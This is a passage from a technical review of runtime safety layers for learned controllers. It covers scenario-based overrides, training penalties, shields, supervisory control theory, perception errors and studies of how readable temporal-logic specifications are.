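The researchers wrote three policies for slowing down and two for recovering afterwards. Such policies differ mainly in how abrupt they are. A direct cut frees the link at once, while halving the rate at each step takes six steps to bring a sender from 64 packets per interval down to 1. Recovery can also be abrupt or gradual, and a sender that returns to full speed immediately may overload a link that others have begun to use.

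Ashrov and Katz plotted the sending rates and described the curves, but did not give exact rates. They present the study as a demonstration that the approach is feasible. To judge how useful the mode is, readers would also need to know how much bandwidth the other senders gained and the yielding sender lost.

The neural network probably keeps outputting rate increases under such a rule, because slowing the sender down leads to short delays and few lost packets, which are normally reasons to send faster. The scenario therefore has to correct the rate repeatedly for as long as the mode lasts.

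### Low-confidence actions on a small robot

The second study used agents that steer a small robot to a target and succeed between 4% and 96% of the time. Ashrov and Katz ran each agent from 100 starting points, with and without an override rule, and compared collisions, successes and numbers of steps. They report the results as graphs and describe the trends without giving exact figures. Even with exact figures, a modest effect on a single agent would be hard to detect, because 100 runs give a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points if the agent succeeds about half the time.

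The rule rejects any action to which the network assigns a probability below a threshold. It does not define a collision or use the robot's distance from obstacles, so a dangerous action passes if the network assigns it a high probability.

The rule makes the agent's choices less random. In the earlier example, the network gave Forward a probability of 0.2, Left 0.5 and Right 0.3. A threshold of 0.25 removes Forward and raises Left to 0.625. A threshold of 0.4 leaves only Left. An engineer could get the same result without a scenario by always taking the action with the highest probability, so a test of the rule should include that alternative.

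A threshold that is too high can also leave the robot with no action. With three actions, at least one always has a probability of 1/3 or more, but a threshold above 1/3 can still reject all of them. For example, a threshold of 0.4 rejects every action if the probabilities are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. This is most likely when the network is uncertain, which is when a sensible alternative matters most.

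Ashrov and Katz also wrote a rule, closer to a safety requirement, that keeps the robot from driving forward when the distance to an obstacle ahead is below 0.22. They give no result for this rule.

### Proxy events

In both studies, a scenario receives the network's output too late to change it in the same step. For example, suppose Aurora's network outputs a sending rate of 8 and an override scenario is supposed to halve it. When the engine selects Output(8), it triggers the override and actuator scenarios at the same time, so the actuator is already sending at 8 by the time the override scenario can react.

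Blocking does not solve this, because a scenario has to declare its blocks before the network's output is available to it. It can enforce a fixed cap by blocking every rate above 5, but not a rate of half the network's output. Blocking cannot enforce the robot's confidence rule either, because that rule also depends on the network's next action.

Ashrov and Katz worked around the problem with proxy events, which spread one decision over two rounds. In a simplified version, the network's choice appears in the first round as the event Choice(8). The override scenario waits for this event and then requests Output(4), which the actuator carries out.

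The workaround requires changing some existing scenarios to use a different event. It also requires a scenario that passes on the network's choice unchanged when no override applies. This weakens one of the main arguments for the method, that engineers can add a rule without changing the rest of the program.

Further rules add work. If another engineer wants to cap the rate at 3, the cap must apply to the halved rate, not the network's original choice. This may require a second proxy event between the two rules, and whoever adds it has to know about both rules.

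### Modifier scenarios

Ashrov and Katz proposed modifier scenarios to make proxy events unnecessary. A modifier scenario acts after the engine picks an event but before the engine notifies the other scenarios.

The mechanism can be written as a function f. If the engine picks a candidate event e while the modifier is in state q, it announces f(q, e) instead of e. For Aurora, the modifier would need two states:

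- f(normal, Output(r)) = Output(r)
- f(yielding, Output(r)) = Output(r/2)

The table compares the three versions for a network that chooses a rate of 8.

| Version | Events that the other scenarios receive | Rate sent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenario | Output(8) | 8 |
| Proxy event | Choice(8), then Output(4) | 4 |
| Modifier scenario | Output(4) | 4 |

With a modifier, the decision again takes one round, and the engineer does not have to edit the sensor, network or actuator scenarios. A modifier can also express override rules that depend on the network's output, which blocking alone cannot do.

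Unlike a scenario that only waits and blocks, a modifier can introduce an event that no scenario requested, such as Output(4) here. If the replacement may also be an event that another scenario blocks, the modifier can override that scenario's safety rule. Engineers would therefore have to check the program's safety properties again after adding a modifier.

A program with two modifiers would also need a rule for the order in which they apply. Suppose one halves the rate and the other raises any rate below 3 to 3. If the network chooses 4, the final rate is 3 if the halving comes first and 2 if it comes second. Katz had criticised ordinary override code for leaving this kind of precedence unclear.

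Ashrov and Katz left adding modifiers to the existing software packages to later work. Yaacov and colleagues note that BPpy can change a learned controller's actions before passing them to the environment. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) describes rules that also adjust the proposed action directly, but a program learns these rules from data instead of an engineer writing them as scenarios.

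### A scenario as a penalty during training

A runtime override leaves the network unchanged, so the network keeps proposing the actions that the rule rejects. Yerushalmi and colleagues instead ran a scenario alongside Aurora's training. The scenario did not stop any action. It lowered the reward whenever the network chose an action that the scenario blocked. If R̃ is the reward from the environment, the network received

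αR̃ − Δ for a blocked action, and R̃ for any other.

The researchers set α to 0 and the penalty to 4.5, so a blocked action evidently earned −4.5 regardless of its ordinary reward. They found the penalty by trial and error. Penalties below 2 were too weak to change the network's behaviour, and penalties of 10 or more disrupted its main task.

The study's only scenario was designed to keep Aurora from taking over a shared link. It treats each decision as one of three events, "increase", "decrease" or "keep", and is meant to block a third consecutive increase. In the printed code, however, the block takes effect only after the third increase, so it would penalise the fourth. The mistake is easy to overlook even though the scenario is only about twenty lines long.

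The penalty greatly reduced the unwanted behaviour:

| | Ordinary training | Training with the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode of 400 steps | 35–45 | 1–2 |
| Frequency of violations | 9–11% | 0.34% |
| Epochs needed to learn a good policy | about 3,000 | about 40,000 |

Both networks eventually reached a similar reward, but the scenario made training about 13 times as long. The researchers compared one agent of each kind and call the study a work in progress.

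The rule is also a rough stand-in for fairness. A sender that repeatedly increases its rate twice and then holds it steady once never breaks the rule, yet its rate keeps climbing. Yerushalmi and colleagues counted runs of increases but did not measure how much bandwidth other senders received. Their scenario received the controller's actions but not the state of the network, so it could not make an exception when no other sender was using the link.

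### Scenarios as constraints with adjustable weights

A fixed penalty becomes harder to choose as the number of rules grows, because each new rule may upset the balance among the others. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (2022), Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues let the training program adjust each rule's weight.

They trained a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, to reach a target without a map. Its network receives seven distance readings and the position of the target, and chooses between moving forward, turning left and turning right. Each turn is 30 degrees. Ordinary training produced agents with three bad habits, and the researchers wrote one scenario against each:

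- After a turn in one direction, the scenario blocks turns in the other direction until the robot moves forward.
- The robot may not turn more than 180 degrees in one direction, since a turn the other way would be shorter.
- When the target is straight ahead and the way is clear, the robot may not turn.

For rule k, let C_k be the expected number of blocked actions per episode and d_k the number that the engineers are prepared to accept. Training tries to maximise

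αJ − Σ λ_k C_k,

where J is the expected reward. The weight λ_k rises while C_k is above d_k and falls when it is below. In other words, a rule that the robot often breaks gradually counts for more.

This method is known to be unstable, because the rule weights can grow so quickly that the agent never learns its main task. Corsi and colleagues therefore made all the weights add up to 1 and gave the rules at most half of the total. For example, if two rules have weights of 0.2 and 0.1, the reward has a weight of 0.7. The rule weights stay at zero until the robot has succeeded in more than 60% of the last 100 episodes, and then they change slowly.

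The researchers trained more than 100 networks with each method. The three habits occurred about 13, 3 and 17 times per episode under ordinary training, and almost disappeared with the scenarios. On average, the robot reached its target without a collision about 95% of the time with the scenarios, compared with 87% under ordinary training, although none of the rules mentions collisions. This may be because the rules steered the agent away from wasteful behaviour early enough for it to practise useful behaviour instead.

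Corsi and colleagues also tested two alternatives. Fixed penalties, as in the Aurora study, left more violations. The standard method with adjustable weights reduced violations but did not reach a high success rate. In trials, a physical Turtlebot behaved much as it had in simulation.

### What verification found in the trained robots

Corsi and colleagues also selected 60 networks from each kind of training, all with success rates above 85%, and used a solver to search all possible inputs for violations. Each search had a limit of 36 hours.

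| Rule | Ordinary training: violation found, rule proved, out of time | Training with scenarios: violation found, rule proved, out of time |
|---|---|---|
| No turning back and forth | 60, 0, 0 | 22, 38, 0 |
| No turns above 180 degrees | 51, 0, 9 | 0, 41, 19 |
| No turning when the way is clear | 60, 0, 0 | 9, 34, 17 |

Training with scenarios brought a large improvement, since no ordinarily trained network provably obeyed any of the rules. But the solver found that 22 of the 60 networks trained with scenarios could still turn back and forth, and at most 34 of the 60 passed all three checks. The paper's introduction describes the resulting agents as safe in any environment, but its limitations section states that the method gives no complete guarantee.

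An engineer could get such a guarantee by also running the scenarios as overrides, since the engine never selects a blocked event. But rules that work well as training penalties can be dangerous as strict prohibitions. Suppose the robot has turned left as far as it is allowed to. The second scenario then blocks another left turn, and the first blocks a right turn until the robot moves forward. If Ashrov and Katz's obstacle rule is also active and something is in front of the robot, that rule blocks Forward too, and the program deadlocks. During training, a robot in this position would turn away and incur a penalty.

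Corsi and colleagues tested between one and three rules at a time and leave larger sets to future work.

### Later trials with BPpy

Two later studies tested scenarios together with learning or generated code, but not as overrides for a deployed controller. Yaacov and colleagues built a puzzle in which an opponent randomly flips rows and columns of a grid of switches, and a learning agent tries to get as many switches on at once as possible. The scenarios describe the game, and the network learns the moves that they leave open. The agent beat a greedy strategy on grids of 4 × 4 to 6 × 6 and matched it on a 3 × 3 grid. The researchers did not evaluate how easy the framework is to use, leaving that for future work.

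The Taki study by Ashrov and colleagues tests more closely whether new scenarios fit into an existing program. The strategy that the language model wrote as scenarios won 64.9% of 10,000 games against a player that chose legal cards at random. Against three strategies that the same model had written in ordinary Python, it won between 51.2% and 52.3% of games. The margins over the Python strategies are small, and the researchers generated each strategy only once, so another attempt could have reversed the order.

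The game also shows how heavily a new scenario may depend on the old ones. The researchers' strategy scenarios leave the code for the rules unchanged and request preferred cards with a stronger priority. But each has to keep its own record of the player's hand, and after an action card it has to wait for a special event marking the end of the move. An engineer who did not know about this event could write a scenario that acts too early. Proxy events create a similar dependence on conventions elsewhere in the program.

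Ashrov and colleagues did not measure how easily people could understand, maintain or review the scenarios, although Katz had proposed the method largely for these qualities. They plan to study them with more complex systems, including autonomous robots.

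## What each guarantee depends on

People who disagree about what a safety guarantee may rest on often have different guarantees in mind. Proponents of safety layers make three claims that are easy to run together:

- The layer enforces its rules, so no forbidden action gets through.
- The rules never conflict, so at least one permitted action always remains.
- The system avoids harm, meaning that it never reaches an unsafe state.

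A layer can provide one of these guarantees without providing another. The cart's one-step check always enforces its rule, but can leave the cart with no permitted action. Kim and colleagues' rules always left their robot a command, but it sometimes hit obstacles its sensors had missed. Desai and colleagues' decision module always switched correctly, but their drone still crashed when the safe controller ran too late.

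| Approach | Enforces its rules? | Rules never conflict? | Avoids harm? | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written checks | yes, unless later code overwrites the result | no guarantee | only if refusing an action is harmless, or the author foresaw the consequences | the author's reasoning and the order of the code |
| Backup controller | yes | yes, because the backup always supplies an action | yes, if the system starts in a recoverable state and moves as modelled | the backup, the decision module, the model, the sensors and the timing |
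| Computed shield | yes | yes, inside the winning region | yes, if the environment does only what the model allows | the specification, the model, the sensors and the program that computes the shield |
| Safety filter | yes, if the solver finds a command in time | yes, if the barrier function is valid or an earlier safe plan remains | yes, if the model of motion and its error limits are right | the barrier function or known safe set, the model, the sensors and the solver |
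| Scenarios | yes for blocks, unless a modifier replaces the event | yes, once a complete search finds no deadlock | only if a scenario also models the environment and the rules exclude every immediate harm | the author of each rule, the execution engine and any model of the environment |

The row for shields describes those that guarantee safety absolutely. Shields that allow a limited risk guarantee safety only with some probability, and Heck and colleagues proved that no such shield can always stay within its risk limit and also never interfere with a safe policy.

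### Supervisors that disable events

Scenario programs and shields both fit an older theory. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, Ramadge and Wonham (1987) treat a system as a source of events. A supervisor follows these events and can disable some of them, called controllable events, but it cannot make an event happen. Events it cannot disable, such as a gust of wind, are uncontrollable.

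Let L be the set of event sequences that the system can produce, and K the part of L that the specification allows. For a safety property, a supervisor can hold the system to exactly K if and only if, for every sequence s in K and every uncontrollable event u,

if su is in L, then su is in K.

Let K be the set of event sequences that the specification allows. A supervisor can enforce K exactly only if no event it cannot prevent would turn an allowed sequence into a forbidden one. If K fails this test, it still has a largest subset that passes, and the supervisor for that subset disables as little as possible. If that subset is empty, no supervisor can enforce the specification.

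In the water tank, the supervisor can control the command to open the valve but not the inflow that follows. Opening the valve at 95 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but the largest enforceable part of the specification excludes it because the supervisor could not stop the inflow. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield also excluded it.

Könighofer and colleagues place shielding within supervisory control theory by treating the shield as a high-level controller that disables some of the learning agent's actions. Scenarios that wait and block fit the theory just as well, because blocking an event disables it. Under Katz's convention, override scenarios may not block sensor inputs, so those inputs are uncontrollable in the theory's sense. A layer of such scenarios and a shield are both supervisors, but people write the scenarios by hand, while a program computes the shield.

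The match is not perfect. Modifier scenarios and post-shields replace one event with another, which a supervisor cannot do. The basic theory also lets a supervisor disable everything, assuming that nothing then happens. This assumption holds for a bank transfer, but a rolling cart keeps moving, so for moving systems engineers must also require that some action always remains enabled.

### Where the stronger guarantee comes from

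A shield usually comes with a stronger guarantee because its algorithm looks ahead through an environment model. If both layers are supervisors, the difference in notation cannot explain the stronger guarantee. Könighofer and colleagues make a similar distinction within runtime enforcement. Traditional methods check only the events so far and step in when the next one would break the specification, which may be too late for a learning system. Newer methods also account for what the environment could do next.

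A scenario program can have the same guarantee if it has the same information. Suppose its scenarios block every action that could cause a crash in the next step, another scenario describes every way the cart can move, and a complete search finds no deadlock. Then a cart that starts safe never crashes, because a permitted action always remains and every permitted action leads to another safe state. The corrected cart scenario meets these conditions.

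The computed shield still has one advantage, which is that it blocks only what it must under its model. Handwritten scenarios can be needlessly strict and still pass the deadlock check. For example, a scenario that always blocks coasting and accelerating would pass, but a cart at rest would never move.

### When no permitted action remains

A scenario program stops when it deadlocks. For a job scheduler, this may mean a delay and a restart, but a moving vehicle keeps moving without a controller. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a safety layer cannot halt the environment while it decides. One of their own methods analyses upcoming decisions while the system runs, and its computing time has no guaranteed upper limit, so they consider it suitable only where the agent can wait without harm.

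A program that computes shields detects an unrealisable specification before anyone uses the vehicle, but its check covers only what is in the model. A gust stronger than any in the model can still push the vehicle out of the winning region.

For such cases, Könighofer and colleagues want designers to define a fallback, either a fixed action such as braking or landing, or whichever action is least risky. A fallback always gives the vehicle a command, but the result isn't proven safe. For example, braking cannot save the cart at d = 0 and v = 3. A backup controller avoids this situation by taking over earlier, while it can still succeed.

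Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, call a state "stuck" if the shield permits no action there. Their basic shield applies a fixed threshold, here called λ, to the risk over the next n steps. A fixed threshold can leave the agent stuck, unlike the δ-shield's relative threshold.

In return, the fixed threshold provides a limit for the whole run. If the system starts safe, never gets stuck and always knows its true state, the probability of harm within m steps is at most

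1 − (1 − λ)^m.

For λ = 0.1 and m = 4, this is 0.34, the same risk as when the agent always took action B in the earlier four-step example. The formula does not include the look-ahead n. Scarbro and colleagues explain that a longer look-ahead may make a particular system safer but does not improve the bound for systems in general.

They suggest that a stuck agent could take another sensor reading, halt, raise an alarm or hand over to a person. An aircraft taxiing slowly may have time for any of these, but a car at motorway speed may not. On a fast vehicle, a program that merely stops is unacceptable. The most defensible arrangement combines a proof that some permitted action always remains while the model is accurate with a tested fallback for when it isn't.

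### Wrong models

Suppose engineers compute a shield for the cart from a model in which braking stops the cart instantly from any speed. The shield would permit acceleration at d = 3 and v = 2, because in the model the cart could still stop at d = 0. The real cart would crash, even though the algorithm computed the shield correctly and the shield enforced its rules correctly.

Könighofer and colleagues, who develop shields, acknowledge that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model". In the lecture *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, Könighofer (2026) called the availability of an accurate model the method's "central assumption".

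Their defence is that engineers can check a stated assumption. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) offer a guarantee only if the model allows every change of state that the real environment can produce and the measurements have the stated error distribution. To check these conditions, a team can compare recorded drives or flights with the model before deployment, and can keep comparing while the system runs. For example, a monitor could raise an alarm if a tank lost three litres in a second with its valve closed.

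This is an advantage over a hand-written check, whose assumptions about the world are usually unwritten. Checking has limits, though. If 1,000 independent recorded steps all fit the model, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of departures is still about 0.3% per step. At that rate, another 1,000 steps would have a 95% chance of containing at least one departure. A monitor also detects a departure only after it has happened. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method by Fisac and others that measures disturbances during operation and adapts the safety layer to them, but a sudden increase in disturbances can still make the system temporarily unsafe.

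### Models learned from observed behaviour

If nobody has a model, a program can try to learn one from the agent's experience. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, do this while the agent trains. Their program stores past sequences of actions and results as a tree, merges branches that behaved alike, and regularly computes a new shield from the merged model. Merging lets the shield block an action that the agent has never tried in a given situation, because the action went wrong in a similar one.

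Early in training, the program has little evidence that two situations differ, and merging them too soon would make safe actions look dangerous. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two situations only if they share a sufficiently long continuation. Their shield also treats untried actions as safe, since the agent could not explore otherwise. As a result, the shield often cannot prevent a mistake until the agent has made it once. No shield can avoid this problem entirely, because, as Könighofer and colleagues point out, no method can guarantee that even the first step is safe in a completely unknown environment.

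In seven simulated tasks, with 30 training runs each, the learned shields led to fewer episodes with undesired behaviour than either training without a shield or an existing method that also needs no model. In a car-racing task, they cut these episodes by about 77% compared with no shield. On a small grid with a second, randomly moving robot, the average fell only from 6,996 to 5,623 such episodes per training run.

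Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe once the learned model covers everything the real system can do. They expect training to reach this point only in the limit, after the agent has explored every action still open to it. They also removed from the tasks any randomness that the shield could not observe. The method therefore reduces accidents in training, but would be a poor choice where even one is unacceptable.

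### Proofs with parameters that change at runtime

In Feng and colleagues' approach, an expert writes the equations of motion but leaves some quantities unknown, and proves the shield safe for every value those quantities could have. During operation, the shield narrows the range of possible values and becomes less strict.

One example is a train that must stop before a given point, but whose actual braking may differ from the braking it commands. Suppose the shield initially has to rely on a lower bound of 0.5 metres per second squared for the deceleration under full braking. At 20 metres per second, it must allow 20²/(2 · 0.5) = 400 metres for braking. If measurements show that the deceleration is at least 0.9 metres per second squared, the braking distance falls to about 222 metres, and the train can keep its speed for longer.

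The expert has to prove several things in advance:

- Every permitted action preserves a condition that implies safety.
- At least one permitted action always exists while that condition holds.
- Better information never turns a state that counted as safe into one that counts as unsafe.

The measurements are noisy, so each new estimate has a small chance of being wrong. The shield deducts each of these chances from a fixed safety budget. With a budget of 10⁻⁷ per episode, the chance of any harm in 10,000 episodes is at most 0.001. The agent may learn when to use the budget and how to combine measurements, but it must make these choices without seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could keep only the measurements that happen to let it go faster.

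Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulations of two train tasks, a robot looking for a bridge at night, and an aircraft avoiding another aircraft. No shielded agent reached an unsafe state. In the aircraft task, the unshielded agents crashed 987 times on average during training and 25 times in testing. Their average reward was 6.7, compared with 6.6 for the adaptive shield and 4.5 for a fixed shield, which could not update its estimates. The robot with the fixed shield never learned to cross the river, because the shield could not use what the robot's lamp revealed about the bridge's position.

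The simulated environments satisfied the shields' assumptions, so the absence of crashes is stronger evidence for the proof than for the accuracy of the models. If a train's brakes responded in a way the equations do not allow, the guarantee would no longer hold, and more measurements would not restore it.

### Wrong or incomplete sensor readings

Even a perfect model does not help a safety layer whose estimate of the current state is wrong. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that a shield can keep a system out of states marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

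To allow for a reading of d that may be off by one cell, the cart's layer should permit an action only if it is safe at all three possible distances. If the reading is 3 at speed 2, the true distance may be 2, so the cart has to brake, although it could coast if the reading were exact.

This caution can leave the layer with no action to permit. If the reading is 1 at speed 2, the true distance may be 0, and then even braking ends in a crash. A layer that remembers the previous step can avoid this problem. If it let the cart coast in that step only because at least 3 cells were free, at least 1 must remain, so the layer can rule out a distance of 0 and the cart can brake safely.

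In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), Carr and colleagues build a shield that tracks every state consistent with the observations so far and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. The weakness is that a state with a probability of one in ten thousand counts as much as one with a probability of a half.

Scarbro and colleagues have the perception network output a set of possible states meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The shield then allows only actions that are safe in every state in the set. They claim local safety in the abstract, but in the formal section they leave the proof to future work. The probability holds for situations like those in the calibration data, but a shielded agent visits different ones.

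Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, instead estimate from labelled data how often the network mistakes each state for another. Since the data are limited, each estimate is a range. The shield allows an action only if the chance that it is acceptable in the true state is at least β for all probabilities consistent with these ranges.

In their example, the system is in state 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise in state 2. The network now gives an output that it produces in state 1 with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and in state 2 with one between 0.2 and 0.4. The lowest possible probability of state 1 is now

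(0.4 · 0.7) / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) ≈ 0.54.

The highest is about 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1 and β is 0.6, the shield blocks it.

Scarbro and Mangal compared shields on several simulated tasks. In one, an aircraft follows the centre line of a taxiway using camera images. In another, a robot crosses a grid of 49 cells and gets only three different observations. They ran each setting 200 times, and the table shows the setting with the fewest failures for each shield.

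| What the shield keeps track of | Taxiing aircraft: failed, stuck | Robot on grid: failed, stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 8.5%, 91.5% | about 1–2%, 98–99% |
| All possible states (Carr and colleagues) | almost all runs blocked from the start | about 1–2%, 98–99% |
| One estimated probability per state | 35.5%, 15.5% | 16%, 52% |
| A range of probabilities per state | 25.5%, 21.5% | 6%, 80% |

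The shield with ranges offers the best balance if failures matter most, but it still completed only 53% of the taxiing runs and 14% of those on the grid. With settings chosen to complete the most runs instead, simpler shields usually did better. With a different set of taxiing data, the shield of Scarbro and colleagues failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, compared with 32% and 46% for the shield with ranges. In a pole-balancing task where each observation almost identified the state, every shield that the researchers could run completed about 97% to 99% of runs. Ambiguous observations therefore seem to cause most of the incomplete runs in the other tasks.

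The formal guarantee is weak over long runs. If a permitted action keeps the system safe for one step with probability γ, the shield guarantees safety for H steps with probability (βγ)^H. Even with γ = 1 and the highest β tested, 0.95, this probability is only 0.36 over the 20 steps of the taxiing task. The guarantee also assumes that the estimated ranges contain the true error rates.

A safety layer can also correct the state estimate that the controller receives, without changing the controller. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested this on simulated cars that use camera images to keep their lane and their distance. Their program learns which true states could have produced each estimate and passes the riskiest one to the controller. If the estimated distance to the next car in fog is 40 metres but the true distance could be 25, the controller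 acts on 25. Of 45 scenarios in which the original system broke a safety requirement, the correction kept 33 safe. In the other 12, the learned set of possible states did not fully cover the perception network's actual errors. Miao and colleagues therefore call their guarantees "semi-formal".

Falsified readings are harder to handle than ordinary errors. Scarbro and Mangal searched within their estimated ranges for the error rates that caused the most failures. At those rates, the shield with ranges failed in 27% of taxiing runs, not much more than before, and got stuck in 34.5%. But an attacker can go outside ranges estimated from ordinary errors. If the readings are consistent but false, a safety layer will approve actions that would be safe only if the readings were true, so engineers need a separate way to detect false readings, such as an independent sensor.

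## How easily the rules can be read, checked and changed

Katz recommends scenarios mainly because they should be easy to maintain. Maintenance consists of several tasks, and a notation may help with one and not with another:

- reading a rule and understanding what it requires;
- predicting how the system will behave under it;
- adding a rule without disturbing the others;
- finding conflicts between rules;
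- adjusting the rules when the environment changes.

### Reading and writing temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how people misunderstand linear temporal logic. The idea came from a research talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of the logic noticed.

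In a first round, 90 students wrote questions for one another, which helped the researchers find likely misunderstandings. Three more groups then translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. Most of the questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
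|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

People made about twice as many errors when writing formulas as when reading them. In writing, they most often left out the operator G, "always". Suppose the cart must never accelerate three times in a row, and let a mean that it accelerates in the present step. The correct formula is

G ¬(a ∧ X a ∧ XX a).

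Without the G, the formula applies only to the first three steps of the run, and a shield computed from it would allow any number of accelerations afterwards. Another frequent error was placing a condition at the wrong step. The formula G ((a ∧ X a) → XX ¬a) is also correct, but replacing XX ¬a with X ¬a would forbid the cart from accelerating even twice in a row.

The groups also judged whether a given run satisfied a formula. Here the most common error was forgetting that the right side of "until" must eventually become true. One version of the notation wrote the operator X as "after", and the word's everyday meaning misled some students. The researchers renamed it "next_state", which seems to have helped.

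The researchers in the study had all seen the logic before, and most worked at least partly in formal methods, so their 28% error rate is a warning to anyone who plans to write a shield's specification by hand. However, that rate comes from only 58 answers, and nobody was supposed to test what their formulas meant. Greenman and colleagues think that being able to do so might have reduced the students' errors.

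### Predicting what a specification allows

A person can understand every symbol in a specification and still overlook a dangerous behaviour that it permits. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, a relative of linear temporal logic that can express time limits and conditions on measured quantities.

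Each participant judged 30 cases from a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case showed the starting positions and a specification for the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could meet it.

Participants answered 45% of the cases correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool guaranteed a win, so a person who always answered that a win was guaranteed would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards approval and were usually wrong about specifications that allowed a loss, though usually right about those that guaranteed a win. A safety reviewer with the same tendency would approve faulty rules.

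The researchers presented the specifications as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their scores. The main difficulty was therefore probably thinking through the consequences of the rules rather than decoding the symbols. If so, rewriting the same rules as scenarios would not remove that difficulty. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

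In a follow-up also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people by making them work through examples. They gave 55 participants a similar game with only two possible answers, "valid" and "invalid". Before answering, two groups had to draw either three winning runs to support "valid" or one losing run to support "invalid". One of these groups also received feedback on whether its runs met the specification.

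| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not significant. In the group without feedback, about a third of the runs people drew violated the specification they were meant to illustrate.

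One participant imagined that the robot wanted to get caught, and looked for a way the rules would allow it. The algorithm for a safety game works the same way, but examines every possibility. A program could have answered all the questions in both studies, because the researchers had defined winning exactly. They used the game to represent intentions that are harder to put into a formula, such as watching out for cyclists. A person still has to judge whether a specification captures those intentions correctly.

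Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic specifications as interpretable, or in similar terms. None had tested the claim with people who hadn't written the paper.

### Studies of programmers using scenarios

The studies of scenarios are smaller and come from the people who developed the method. In *Evaluating a Natural Language Interface for Behavioral Programming*, Gordon and Harel compared Java with live sequence charts, the visual language from which scenario-based programming grew. Their 12 participants already knew the charts, most of them from a university course. They had to add behaviour to a simple game that teaches letters and colours.

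Seven people completed the main task in both languages. They took 25.7 minutes on average with the charts and 29.6 minutes with Java, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5). Ten of the 12 participants found the charts easier for this task. The participants did not run their programs, so Gordon and Harel could not count the errors in them.

The task required the player to click a letter and a colour, but the instructions did not specify the order. Participants using the charts tended to fix one order without considering the question, whereas three people raised it while writing Java. The researchers regard this as a benefit of the charts, because a programmer can leave such details aside until they matter. In a safety rule, the same habit could leave a missing requirement unnoticed.

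For *Scenario-Based Programming*, Alexandron, Armoni and colleagues (2014) interviewed nine research students and four of 19 school pupils about projects they had built with live sequence charts. The research students had also used Statecharts, a language in which programmers describe each object's behaviour separately. With live sequence charts, students wrote a new feature before considering how it fitted with the rest, whereas with Statecharts they had to plan the integration first. One student recalled spending hours at the blackboard for the Statecharts project, but added that it was harder anyway because it came first.

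The interviews support Katz's claim that scenarios are easy to add, but they also show that the effects of adding one can be hard to predict. Students often ran the program to find out how a new scenario would interact with the others, and some could not have worked it out in their heads. This does little harm in a student project, but in a safety layer an unexpected interaction might first appear in an accident, so engineers would need to search for conflicts automatically after every change.

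In *A Study on the Comprehensibility of Behavioral Programming Variants*, Ashrov, Sturm and colleagues ran a larger controlled experiment with 109 participants, comparing classical scenarios with a newer kind that has special constructs for context-dependent behaviour. The comparison can help developers choose between the two, but it does not include temporal logic.

None of these studies gave people the same rule both as a scenario and as a formula, and their measures are too different to compare. The evidence therefore shows that people struggle with temporal logic, but not that they would do better with scenarios. Gordon and Harel, in *Evaluating Live Sequence Charts as a Programming Technique for Non-programmers*, proposed an experiment that would count errors and have participants extend a program step by step. A similar experiment with override rules, with one group using scenarios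 and the other temporal logic, would test Katz's claim directly.

### A new rule for the cart

Two changes to the cart show how much work each approach leaves to the engineer. The first is the new rule that the cart must never accelerate three times in a row, perhaps because its load might slip. As a scenario, the rule takes three lines:

```
repeat forever:
    wait until the cart has accelerated twice in a row
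    wait for any action, while blocking acceleration
```

The scenario for the braking distance stays as it is. The two cannot cause a deadlock, because neither blocks braking while the cart is in a safe state.

For a shield, the engineer adds the formula G ¬(a ∧ X a ∧ XX a) and runs the program again. The new game also has to track how many times in a row the cart has just accelerated (zero, one or two), so it can have up to three times as many states. The braking distances do not change.

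The engineer's work is about the same in both cases. The scenario takes effect without a new computation, but a careful engineer would rerun the deadlock check, which also has to search the combined states. Scenarios have a clearer advantage if nobody has written an environment model, or if the shield's specification has become too large for the shield to be recomputed in a reasonable time.

In ordinary code, the rule becomes a new branch that changes a third consecutive acceleration to coasting. The branch can safely go before or after the braking check, because coasting never needs more room than accelerating. The counter for consecutive accelerations is easier to get wrong. Suppose it counts the network's proposals, and an older rule makes the cart accelerate whenever it stands still. If the network proposes coasting at speed 0 and then two accelerations, the older rule changes the coasting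 to acceleration, so the cart accelerates three times in a row but the counter reaches only two. The code must count the actions that the cart carries out, after all the other branches have run.

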